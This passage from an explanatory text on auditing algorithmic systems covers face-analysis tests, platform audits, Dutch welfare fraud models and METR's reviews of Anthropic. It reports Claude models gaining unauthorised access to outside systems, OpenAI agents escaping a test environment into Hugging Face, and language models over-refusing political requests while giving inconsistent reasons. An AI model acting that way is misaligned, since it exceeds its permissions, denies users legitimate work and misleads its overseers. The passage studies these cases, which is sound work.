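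This is good evidence that the products improved, but weaker evidence that the publicity was the reason. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't compare the rates of improvement. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, so it began about half a year before it received the paper. He said IBM had tried to address the questions Buolamwini raised, but that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". Yet IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their updates. The study probably sped up or redirected some work already under way, at least at IBM.

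The improvements may also be narrower than they look. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the photo collection, but the first paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. A company could have tuned its product to parliamentary portraits without improving it much on ordinary snapshots.

Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that IBM's exchange with Buolamwini informed a database of a million face images, which the company unveiled in 2019. IBM was trying to fix unequal accuracy, but it took the photos from the sharing site Flickr without asking the site's users or the people pictured.

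### Amazon's objections

Amazon did not accept the re-test, in which Raji and Buolamwini had tested Rekognition, a product Amazon had been selling to police forces. In January 2019 Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published AWS's response, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's main complaint was that Raji and Buolamwini had tested the wrong function. Guessing someone's sex from a photo is facial analysis. Police use facial recognition, which matches a face against a database, and Amazon built it separately with different training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, also called the study misleading for this reason. They have a point, because a 31% error rate in guessing the sex of darker women doesn't mean police have a 31% chance of arresting the wrong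 woman. A group of AI researchers defended the study in an open letter. According to the technology news site DevClass, they said Raji and Buolamwini had wanted to show that such products need rigorous testing on combinations of sex and skin type. The re-test's figures couldn't establish that the worry about police use was justified, but NIST's test of 189 face recognition algorithms later in 2019 did. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

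Wood also objected that the researchers had ignored the confidence score Rekognition gives each result. Amazon told police to disregard anything below 99%, but Raji and Buolamwini took the likelier of the two labels whatever its score. When IBM rebuilt the test for its own product and kept only results above 99%, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Customers who never set a threshold get the higher rate. But a strict threshold may shift the inequality from wrong results to missing ones. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter faces but ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker women, so a customer who discards every uncertain result will most often get no result for darker women.

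Wood's third objection was that the test used an old version of Rekognition, which Amazon had updated in November. He said Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. That sample was much larger than the set of parliamentarians, but his post gives no error rates, and Amazon sorted people by ethnicity, not skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided ethnic categories because skin colour varies so much within them. Amazon also reported no false matches at the 99% threshold when it searched for parliamentarians among a million other faces. It didn't report how many true matches it missed, and a strict threshold usually increases that number.

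Buolamwini (2019) answered the criticism herself in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*. The open letter from AI researchers also called on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police (MIT Technology Review, *AI researchers ask Amazon to stop selling face recognition to law enforcement*). Its signatories included Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS (Computerworld, *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*), and employees of Amazon's competitors.

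Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year in June 2020. The same month, IBM left the facial recognition market and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it. By then, more than two years had passed since *Gender Shades*, and Americans were protesting against racism across the country. The research gave the companies' critics figures to cite, but it probably wouldn't have produced those decisions that month by itself.

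### Donated Instagram feeds

Instagram shows different users different feeds, so AlgorithmWatch collected data from users to test how it ranks posts. For *Undress or fail* (2020), 26 volunteers installed a browser add-on and followed some of 37 professional creators. The add-on recorded which of the creators' posts appeared at the top of the volunteers' feeds. If Instagram's ranking ignored what the photos showed, the mix of posts in the feeds should have been close to the mix the creators had published. Image software classified 21% of the published posts as showing women in bikinis or underwear or bare-chested men, but such posts made up 30% of those in the feeds.

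Facebook, which owned Instagram, replied that the research was flawed and misunderstood how Instagram worked. That criticism is partly fair. The study had only 26 volunteers, and Instagram personalises what each of them sees, so the result may partly reflect what they liked to look at. If posts with bare skin are popular, donated feeds also cannot show whether the ranking system favours bare skin or popularity. But the distinction hardly matters to a creator who depends on Instagram for her income, because in both cases she reaches more people by showing more skin.

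More volunteers would have dealt with the first of these problems, and by 2021 about 1,500 people had installed the add-on. In May of that year Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated data collection. It also alleged that the project breached EU data protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained posts by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted those people's data immediately. Facebook indicated that it would take more formal steps if they couldn't resolve the matter, and AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It ended the project in July 2021 and deleted the data because it did not want to risk a court case against such a large company. Facebook said it had wanted the project to comply with its terms and continue.

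Whatever Facebook intended, its objection ended the test before anyone had established whether the finding was right. EU law has since given researchers some rights to platform data.

### Advertisements shown to teenagers on TikTok

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) relied on one of those rights when they ran automated accounts on TikTok, which broke its terms of service. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data to infer what someone likes. But the Act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. If a cosmetics brand pays a popular creator to praise its lipstick, the video doesn't count. Solarova and colleagues wanted to know whether TikTok obeyed the ban and what happened to videos the ban doesn't cover.

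Researchers set up pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest. All the accounts connected through Germany. For a day, each account searched for its topic while a language model judged which videos were relevant, and the account watched those to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. In December 2025, every account scrolled through its feed for an hour a day for ten days, with both accounts in a pair running at the same time. A second model examined three frames from each video to decide whether it was an advertisement and, if so, what type. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on the type in about nine cases out of ten. The researchers dropped the pair interested in politics because neither the model nor people could label those videos reliably.

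TikTok showed the remaining six accounts 7,095 videos, including 1,346 advertisements of all kinds. The minors' accounts received 265 of these advertisements. TikTok had been paid for 28, creators had labelled another 14 as promotional, and the other 223 had no label.

Solarova and colleagues measured profiling by taking the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracting the share on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 of the 148 advertisements from creators and brands were about beauty (91.9%), compared with 5 of 89 (5.6%) for the other two minors, a difference of 86.3 percentage points. In the table, "creator advertisements" are promotional videos, labelled or not, for which TikTok receives no payment.

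| Interest | Adults, paid advertisements | Adults, creator advertisements | Minors, creator advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 16.4 | 60.5 | 86.3 |
| Fitness | 10.4 | 67.2 | 83.7 |
| Gaming | 14.4 | 87.3 | 93.2 |

The effect for minors is five to eight times as large as the effect of legal paid advertising on adults. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the letter of the ban, but that minors still see highly targeted promotion.

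The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Twenty-eight paid advertisements across three accounts are too few to show that TikTok doesn't profile minors. The fitness account received none, and for the gaming account, where 3 out of 7 matched, the difference was statistically significant and suggested profiling. It seems safe to say that minors saw far fewer paid advertisements than adults, whose accounts received more than 500.

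It is also unclear what the large numbers measure. An account that likes and bookmarks every beauty video will get a feed full of beauty videos, and some of them will be promotional. The baseline comes from accounts with other interests, so it can't separate ad targeting from the ordinary working of a feed that is nearly all about beauty. Solarova and colleagues might reply that this is their complaint, since the ordinary feed delivers the promotion that the law keeps out of the advertising system. That's a reasonable position, but it means that a ban on profiled promotion would have to apply to TikTok's video recommendations in general.

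The significance tests treat each advertisement as an independent observation, although there was only one account for each combination of age and interest, and what was watched on an account one day influenced what it was shown the next. Differences of 80 points would probably remain if more accounts were tested, but smaller ones, such as the difference between minors and adults for gaming, might not.

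If TikTok is complying with the current rule, a regulator has little to enforce, so correction would have to come mainly from lawmakers. Solarova and colleagues recommend that the EU define advertising by its commercial purpose, extend the ban on profiling to match, and require platforms to find and label undisclosed promotion.

### Political criticism and ten language models

Oversight boards can run outside tests too. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, usually works on cases from Meta's platforms. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board tested ten language models from six providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) to find out whether laws against criticising governments affect what the models write for people who live elsewhere.

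The Board picked five places that enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have none or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It wrote seven requests. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the government, and two concerned violence. The Board sent each model every request five times for each of four targets in each place, making 14,000 attempts, which technical failures reduced to 13,524 responses. It sent all the requests in English from an Australian internet address in March 2026. Software classified each response as refusal or compliance, counting a limerick without criticism as a refusal, and matched human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390.

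The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Refusals of the other requests showed no such difference. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused requests about violence 92% of the time for restrictive places and 94% for permissive ones. When they gave opinions, they more often favoured supporting the permissive governments, but they also more often advised against protesting in the restrictive places, frequently citing danger or legal risk.

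The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the critical requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and GPT-5.2 refused 24% and 23%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1%, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so a single company-wide rule at Google looks unlikely.

The thirteen thousand responses cover only ten places. Taiwan, which has strong protection for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the five restrictive places. Of the 252 ways to divide ten places into two groups of five, only two would rank the restrictive group this high or higher, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. But the two groups differ in much besides their speech laws, including how dangerous it is to attend a protest and perhaps how much English text about their politics the developers used in training.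 Taiwan's rate suggests that something other than its own laws affects the models, possibly the political sensitivity of anything connected with China.

The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations for their refusals are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey on the ground that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it produced one against Donald Trump and one against King Charles in all five attempts. The Board makes no finding about the cause of the refusals. Developers may have blocked the material deliberately, the models may have picked up the pattern from their training data, or training meant to protect users from danger may have made them cautious about protests in Saudi Arabia. The last possibility is quite different from importing Saudi censorship, even if the person asking for a flyer gets the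 same refusal. Telling these causes apart would require the training data, or experiments by people who can retrain the models.

The study also tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' optional safety filters switched off. Chatbot users get the model with the company's own instructions and filters, so they may see more or fewer refusals. Two short requests for critical material are a narrow basis for judging how a model handles political speech in general.

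The Board wants developers to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a refusal is due to a legal restriction. It can make binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, but it can only make recommendations about language models. Five of the six providers have no connection with the Board.

### How long a finding lasts

An operator can change its system at any time without telling anyone, and outside test results then describe a version that is no longer in use. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's Rekognition in August 2018, Amazon updated it in November, and the results came out in January 2019. The Oversight Board published its March measurements in July and cautions that they may not hold for later versions of the same models. Solarova and colleagues suspected that earlier findings about TikTok's advertising were already out of date,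 so they began by reading its current policies and reviewing about 50 videos by hand.

However, an update doesn't show that the operator has fixed the fault. Amazon could truthfully say that the researchers had used an old version, but outsiders would have had to repeat the test to know whether the new one was better. A later update can also bring back a fault that an earlier one removed. The *Gender Shades* re-test is valuable largely because Raji and Buolamwini used the same photos and method as before. Few outside groups have the time or money to repeat a test this way. Solarova and colleagues' test covered only ten days in one country, yet it needed expensive computers and had people watching the accounts throughout.

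Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditors should monitor systems continuously, estimating the risk that a system breaks a stated limit as its users and data change. Repeated testing, however, makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a group tests a perfectly fair system every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. To bring the yearly risk back to 5%, the group would have to accept only about a 0.1% risk each week. Each test would then need slightly more than twice as many cases to keep the same power to detect a real difference.

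Repeating a test also gives the operator time to learn it. Vadlamani and colleagues recall that Volkswagen engineered its diesel cars to do well in emissions tests. Nobody has shown that the face analysis companies did anything similar, but a familiar set of 1,270 portraits would make it easy. New photos would prevent that, though a change in the error rate might then come from the photos rather than the product. Testers can address this by running both the old set and a new one, which roughly doubles the work.

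## Audits with access to data, code or internal documents

An audit with access uses material from inside the organisation that operates a system, such as case files, source code, internal reports or interviews with staff. An auditor needs such material to check a council's benefit model, for example, because nobody outside the council can send it test cases. Audits with access usually give stronger evidence than outside tests, but the operator often decides what the auditor sees, for how long, and how much of it she may publish.

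### Four levels of access

Take the housing benefit model in the invented city again, which wrongly flags delivery riders more often than other honest claimants. What an auditor can find out about it depends on what she sees:

| Access | A question she can answer | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does an invented rider get a higher score than an office worker who is otherwise identical? | How many real riders the model flags, and how many of those are honest |
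| Individual records | What share of honest riders does the model wrongly flag, compared with other honest claimants? | Which input causes the difference |
| Code and model | How much does an irregular income raise the score? | Why the council chose that input, and what inspectors do with the score |
| Staff and internal documents | Did anyone at the council know about the problem, and when? | Whether the documents and answers are complete |

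An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. With the code but no case files, she could show that an irregular income raises the score, but not how many honest riders' files an inspector has opened. Case files are the most useful for finding unequal treatment, provided they record the model's output, the correct answer and the group each person belongs to.

### Records altered to protect privacy

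Individual records can mislead an auditor if the operator has removed or altered some of the data before sharing them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor performed one of the simplest audit tasks, estimating how far a model's results differed between groups. The auditor received totals, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Two standard privacy protections, sharing as little data as possible and anonymising the rest, could greatly increase the errors in estimates based on individual records.

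Some operators offer auditors synthetic data, which are records of artificial people that software generates from the statistical patterns in the real records. Zaccour and colleagues point out that this can remove unusual cases, which are more likely to be members of minorities, so the data may leave out some of the people the auditor most needs to examine.

Totals can remain more useful after privacy protection. Under differential privacy, the operator adds random noise to each published number so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. One person changes a count by at most one, so the noise can be small. A common method draws it from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 2.8 people if ε is 0.5. If the council's model wrongly flags 1,000 of 10,000 honest claimants, an error of that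 size hardly affects the 10% rate. But if it wrongly flags six of 40 honest riders, the same error moves their rate by about seven percentage points, more than the five-point gap the auditor is looking for.

An auditor who receives only totals depends on what the operator chose to count. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can release poor data and take credit for being open while keeping disparities hidden.

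Limited access has been blamed for much of the methodological dispute that follows audits like ProPublica's. That seems doubtful for COMPAS, because Northpointe and ProPublica mainly disagreed about which rates ought to be equal, and access to the source code would not have settled that.

### When more data can replace access

Operators resist opening up their models, so it would help to know when an auditor can manage without deep access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the probes' depth of access to a model, number of queries and size, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with shallow access and many queries matches one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade depth of access against number of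 queries.

In the first of three tasks, the probe estimated a classifier's demographic parity gap:

gap = |average output for group A − average output for group B|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries and a larger probe helped more than a view of the classifier's internal calculations. Access was decisive in the second task, where a developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as its real answer and the probe had to detect the swap. In the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one layer of a model's internal calculations was crucial, but further layers added little. When the lies were of a kind the probe hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, though a larger probe did.

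Access therefore seems to matter most when the operator may be deceiving the auditor. However, the first result is limited because the classifiers had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. The probes learned from hundreds of examples for which the researchers knew the right answer, and an auditor of a single benefit model has no such examples. The demographic parity gap also doesn't measure whether the outputs are correct. To compare false positive rates, the council's auditor would have to know which claimants were honest, and she can't learn that by querying the model.

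### Three Dutch fraud checks

Dutch public bodies have opened several fraud-detection systems to outsiders, partly because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. One of these bodies is DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile was a set of hand-written rules, not a learned model, and it gave higher risk scores to students who were young, followed a lower level of vocational education or lived close to their parents.

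In June 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers were defending against these accusations had a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile and commissioned the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit to examine it. DUO didn't record students' origins, so the national statistics office linked the agency's files to its own data and returned totals for each group. The analysis eventually covered more than 250,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Preventing Prejudice* (2024) and its addendum found that DUO had given students with a non-European migration background high risk scores, and selected them for checks, more often than students of Dutch origin. None of the rules used origin, but these students more often took vocational courses and lived near their parents.

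The education minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, and that November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The audit and a separate investigation by the accounting firm PwC probably contributed to that. But lawyers and journalists had detected the problem, and DUO had withdrawn the profile, before Algorithm Audit began. The earlier suspicion was based on lawyers' clients, who were not a random sample, and the audit tested it by measuring the whole student population.

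Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. The model consisted of hundreds of decision trees fitted to 12,707 past investigations and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' opinions of people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and its training data and published the results with WIRED as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Access to the model let the reporters change one input while holding the others constant and see how the score changed. The score rose for women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch.

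An outside tester could not have isolated the effect of gender this way, nor could an auditor with only case files, because in real files women differ from men in many ways at once. The method doesn't show how many innocent people the city investigated. The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, so nobody knew the right answer for the rest. By the time the reporters explained what was wrong with the model, Rotterdam had already stopped using it, in 2021, after criticism from the city's own audit office.

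Amsterdam gave outsiders earlier access to Smart Check, a learned model that used 15 characteristics to select welfare applications for extra investigation. The city left out nationality and gender as inputs, chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, and consulted widely. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap in their tests. But in a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The city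 dropped the model in November 2023.

The city's Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had objected before the pilot. Its members feared discrimination, disliked a system that treated applicants as suspects, and doubted that the city needed it. The city went ahead anyway. Their fear of discrimination was better founded than the developers' tests had suggested, although the data showing which groups the model treated worse did not come from the council. A pilot of that length can't give precise error rates for small groups, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. The members' objection to treating applicants as suspects would have applied even if the error rates had been equal.

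### An employment agency in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed job seekers through seven stages of a public hiring service instead of testing one piece of software. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, receives vacancies from employers. An analyst turns each one into search terms, looks for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing organisation Eticas, had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose its matching and ranking method to her or the agency, so it is unclear whether the platform used a learned model or hand-written rules.

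Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor who stopped there would have passed the system. Galdón-Clavell then compared how often women and men reached a shortlist for different kinds of jobs:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
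| Pays €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pays over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, but EU law sets no such threshold. Minimum pay in the jobs matched to women also averaged €1,147 less than in those matched to men, and a gap remained in 15 of 20 sectors.

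The records didn't include qualifications, skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose which vacancies to match them with. That's a fair point, but men and women may still have differed in experience. She doesn't claim to know how much of the gap comes from the candidates, the platform or the analysts.

Some of the figures for smaller groups need checking. According to the paper, 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, which would leave about 378,000, yet it also reports more than 240,000 records each for women and men, or over 480,000 in total. The paper lists 242 non-EU candidates and says that 0.077% of them were forwarded to employers, but one person out of 242 would be 0.4%. The finding on non-binary candidates is stronger than the sample of 285 suggests, because the agency shortlisted 10 of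 them, when the men's rate would have produced about 34. The comparison would be weaker if those 285 records belong to a few people who each appear many times.

The dataset contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. An auditor who receives a file from the operator will find it hard to tell which happened.

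The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall rate halved, from about 18% to 9%, as competition apparently increased. Halving everyone's rate would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else must have narrowed it too. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate change.

Perhaps the most useful findings came from studying how the agency works. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of which filters or search terms they use. Verma and colleagues list poor documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and even auditors with full access cannot examine records that were never kept. The EU research project that funded the audit required it to cover only bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell noted privacy and governance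 risks without measuring them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Much of the outside review of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, concerns catastrophes that haven't happened. Reviewers therefore have no case files in which to count errors, and mostly judge an argument instead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has repeatedly done this for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

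In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low. The company based this on its view that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It also expected monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of the harm that a misaligned model might attempt.

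Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the section's argument for METR in October. They saw only the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

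Their reason for agreeing, that the model can't do much damage, may not hold for the next one. The case for safety would then have to rest on Anthropic's evidence about alignment and safeguards. Even with this limited access, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it and did neither, though METR made some small changes after hearing the company's comments.

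METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a staff survey on how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, which would correct the report but not a model.

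Later reviews did not always involve more access than earlier ones. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For a quick assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

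Outside review can also expose a problem before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests that a configuration error had connected to the open internet. Claude models, which had been told they were in a simulation, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's outside review, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Without that review, they might not have looked at those transcripts so soon. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

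### More access, fewer published details

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company reasoned that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish some information because it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators could see this information and report their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

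The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This finding is more specific and more awkward than the general doubts of the earlier reviews, and it suggests that deeper access made a difference.

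Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would particularly want to see it.

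METR published an unredacted review when it had seen one report, but a heavily redacted assessment when it had seen far more. This may be hard to avoid, because more of an evaluator's evidence is confidential when she has more access to a company's secrets. A right to publish conclusions is worth having, but it does not by itself allow an evaluator to publish the evidence for them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on confidential audits. In Cotra's view, auditing works when the auditor can check a company against settled standards. No settled methods exist for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, Cotra argues, and researchers can't develop them if the evidence stays confidential. This is a strong argument against relying on confidential judgement alone, but a weaker one against giving auditors access, because without METR's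 reviewers the public would have had only Anthropic's account.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Nine months before Anthropic's announcement, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had described how a regular system of such audits might work. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

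Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more internal material, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

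With the grades, readers of METR's reviews would no longer have to work out from a note at the top how much the reviewers saw. The proposal also addresses problems that outside testers face. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change, so an audit of one model version wouldn't cover the next. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen the scope in response to what they found. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions.

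To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They leave open who should pay, but urgently call for alternatives to payment by the company under audit. Some of the many co-authors would carry out such audits themselves, including three who work at METR. They therefore have an interest in more audits, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

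### Who sets the terms

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. OpenAI influenced all three in the only outside investigation of an incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

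A company's less direct influence on an audit is harder to see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw without public notice, and METR left some unflattering claims out of the report. Without such terms, the four competitors might never have taken part. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that the depth of access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The access improved the evidence, but the relationships that secured it also affected what METR wrote.

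Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and it isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These conditions don't address friendships or the fact that Anthropic chose the evaluator.

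Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, whereas a government regulator can give a bank orders. Private groups such as AlgorithmWatch also lack that power and rely on publishing what they find. METR has published its findings too, including some that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The main weakness is that Anthropic could decline to invite METR back after a really damaging finding. Nobody has yet seen how either side would behave in that situation.

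Buolamwini and Gebru tested from outside, so they did not need the companies' permission to measure their systems' errors and could publish every number. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many independent ones with little access. Their experiments suggest using both, because independent testers can measure a disparity with enough queries, but finding out whether the operator is answering honestly requires inside access.

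Access terms also don't have to depend on the operator's goodwill. A public agency has bargaining power before it buys a system but very little afterwards, as Barcelona Activa's position with TalentClue illustrates. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies make access to documentation, operating data and test results a condition of purchase. If the hypothetical council had put such a clause in its contract, the tenants' charity would still have to persuade the council to share the files, but the supplier could no longer make that decision for the council.

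## Reports from users and affected people

People harmed by a system can notice that something is wrong without the operator's permission. Usually one person gets a result that looks like a mistake, mentions it to others, and learns that some of them got the same result. A lawyer, journalist or campaign group may then collect their cases and ask the operator for an explanation. Lawyers and journalists came to suspect the Dutch student grant checks this way, before any auditor had seen the data. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents complained for years before anyone established what the model had done.

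### How the childcare model chose families

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount afterwards, so families sometimes have to pay money back. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a machine learning model to find applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked from parliamentary papers and an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

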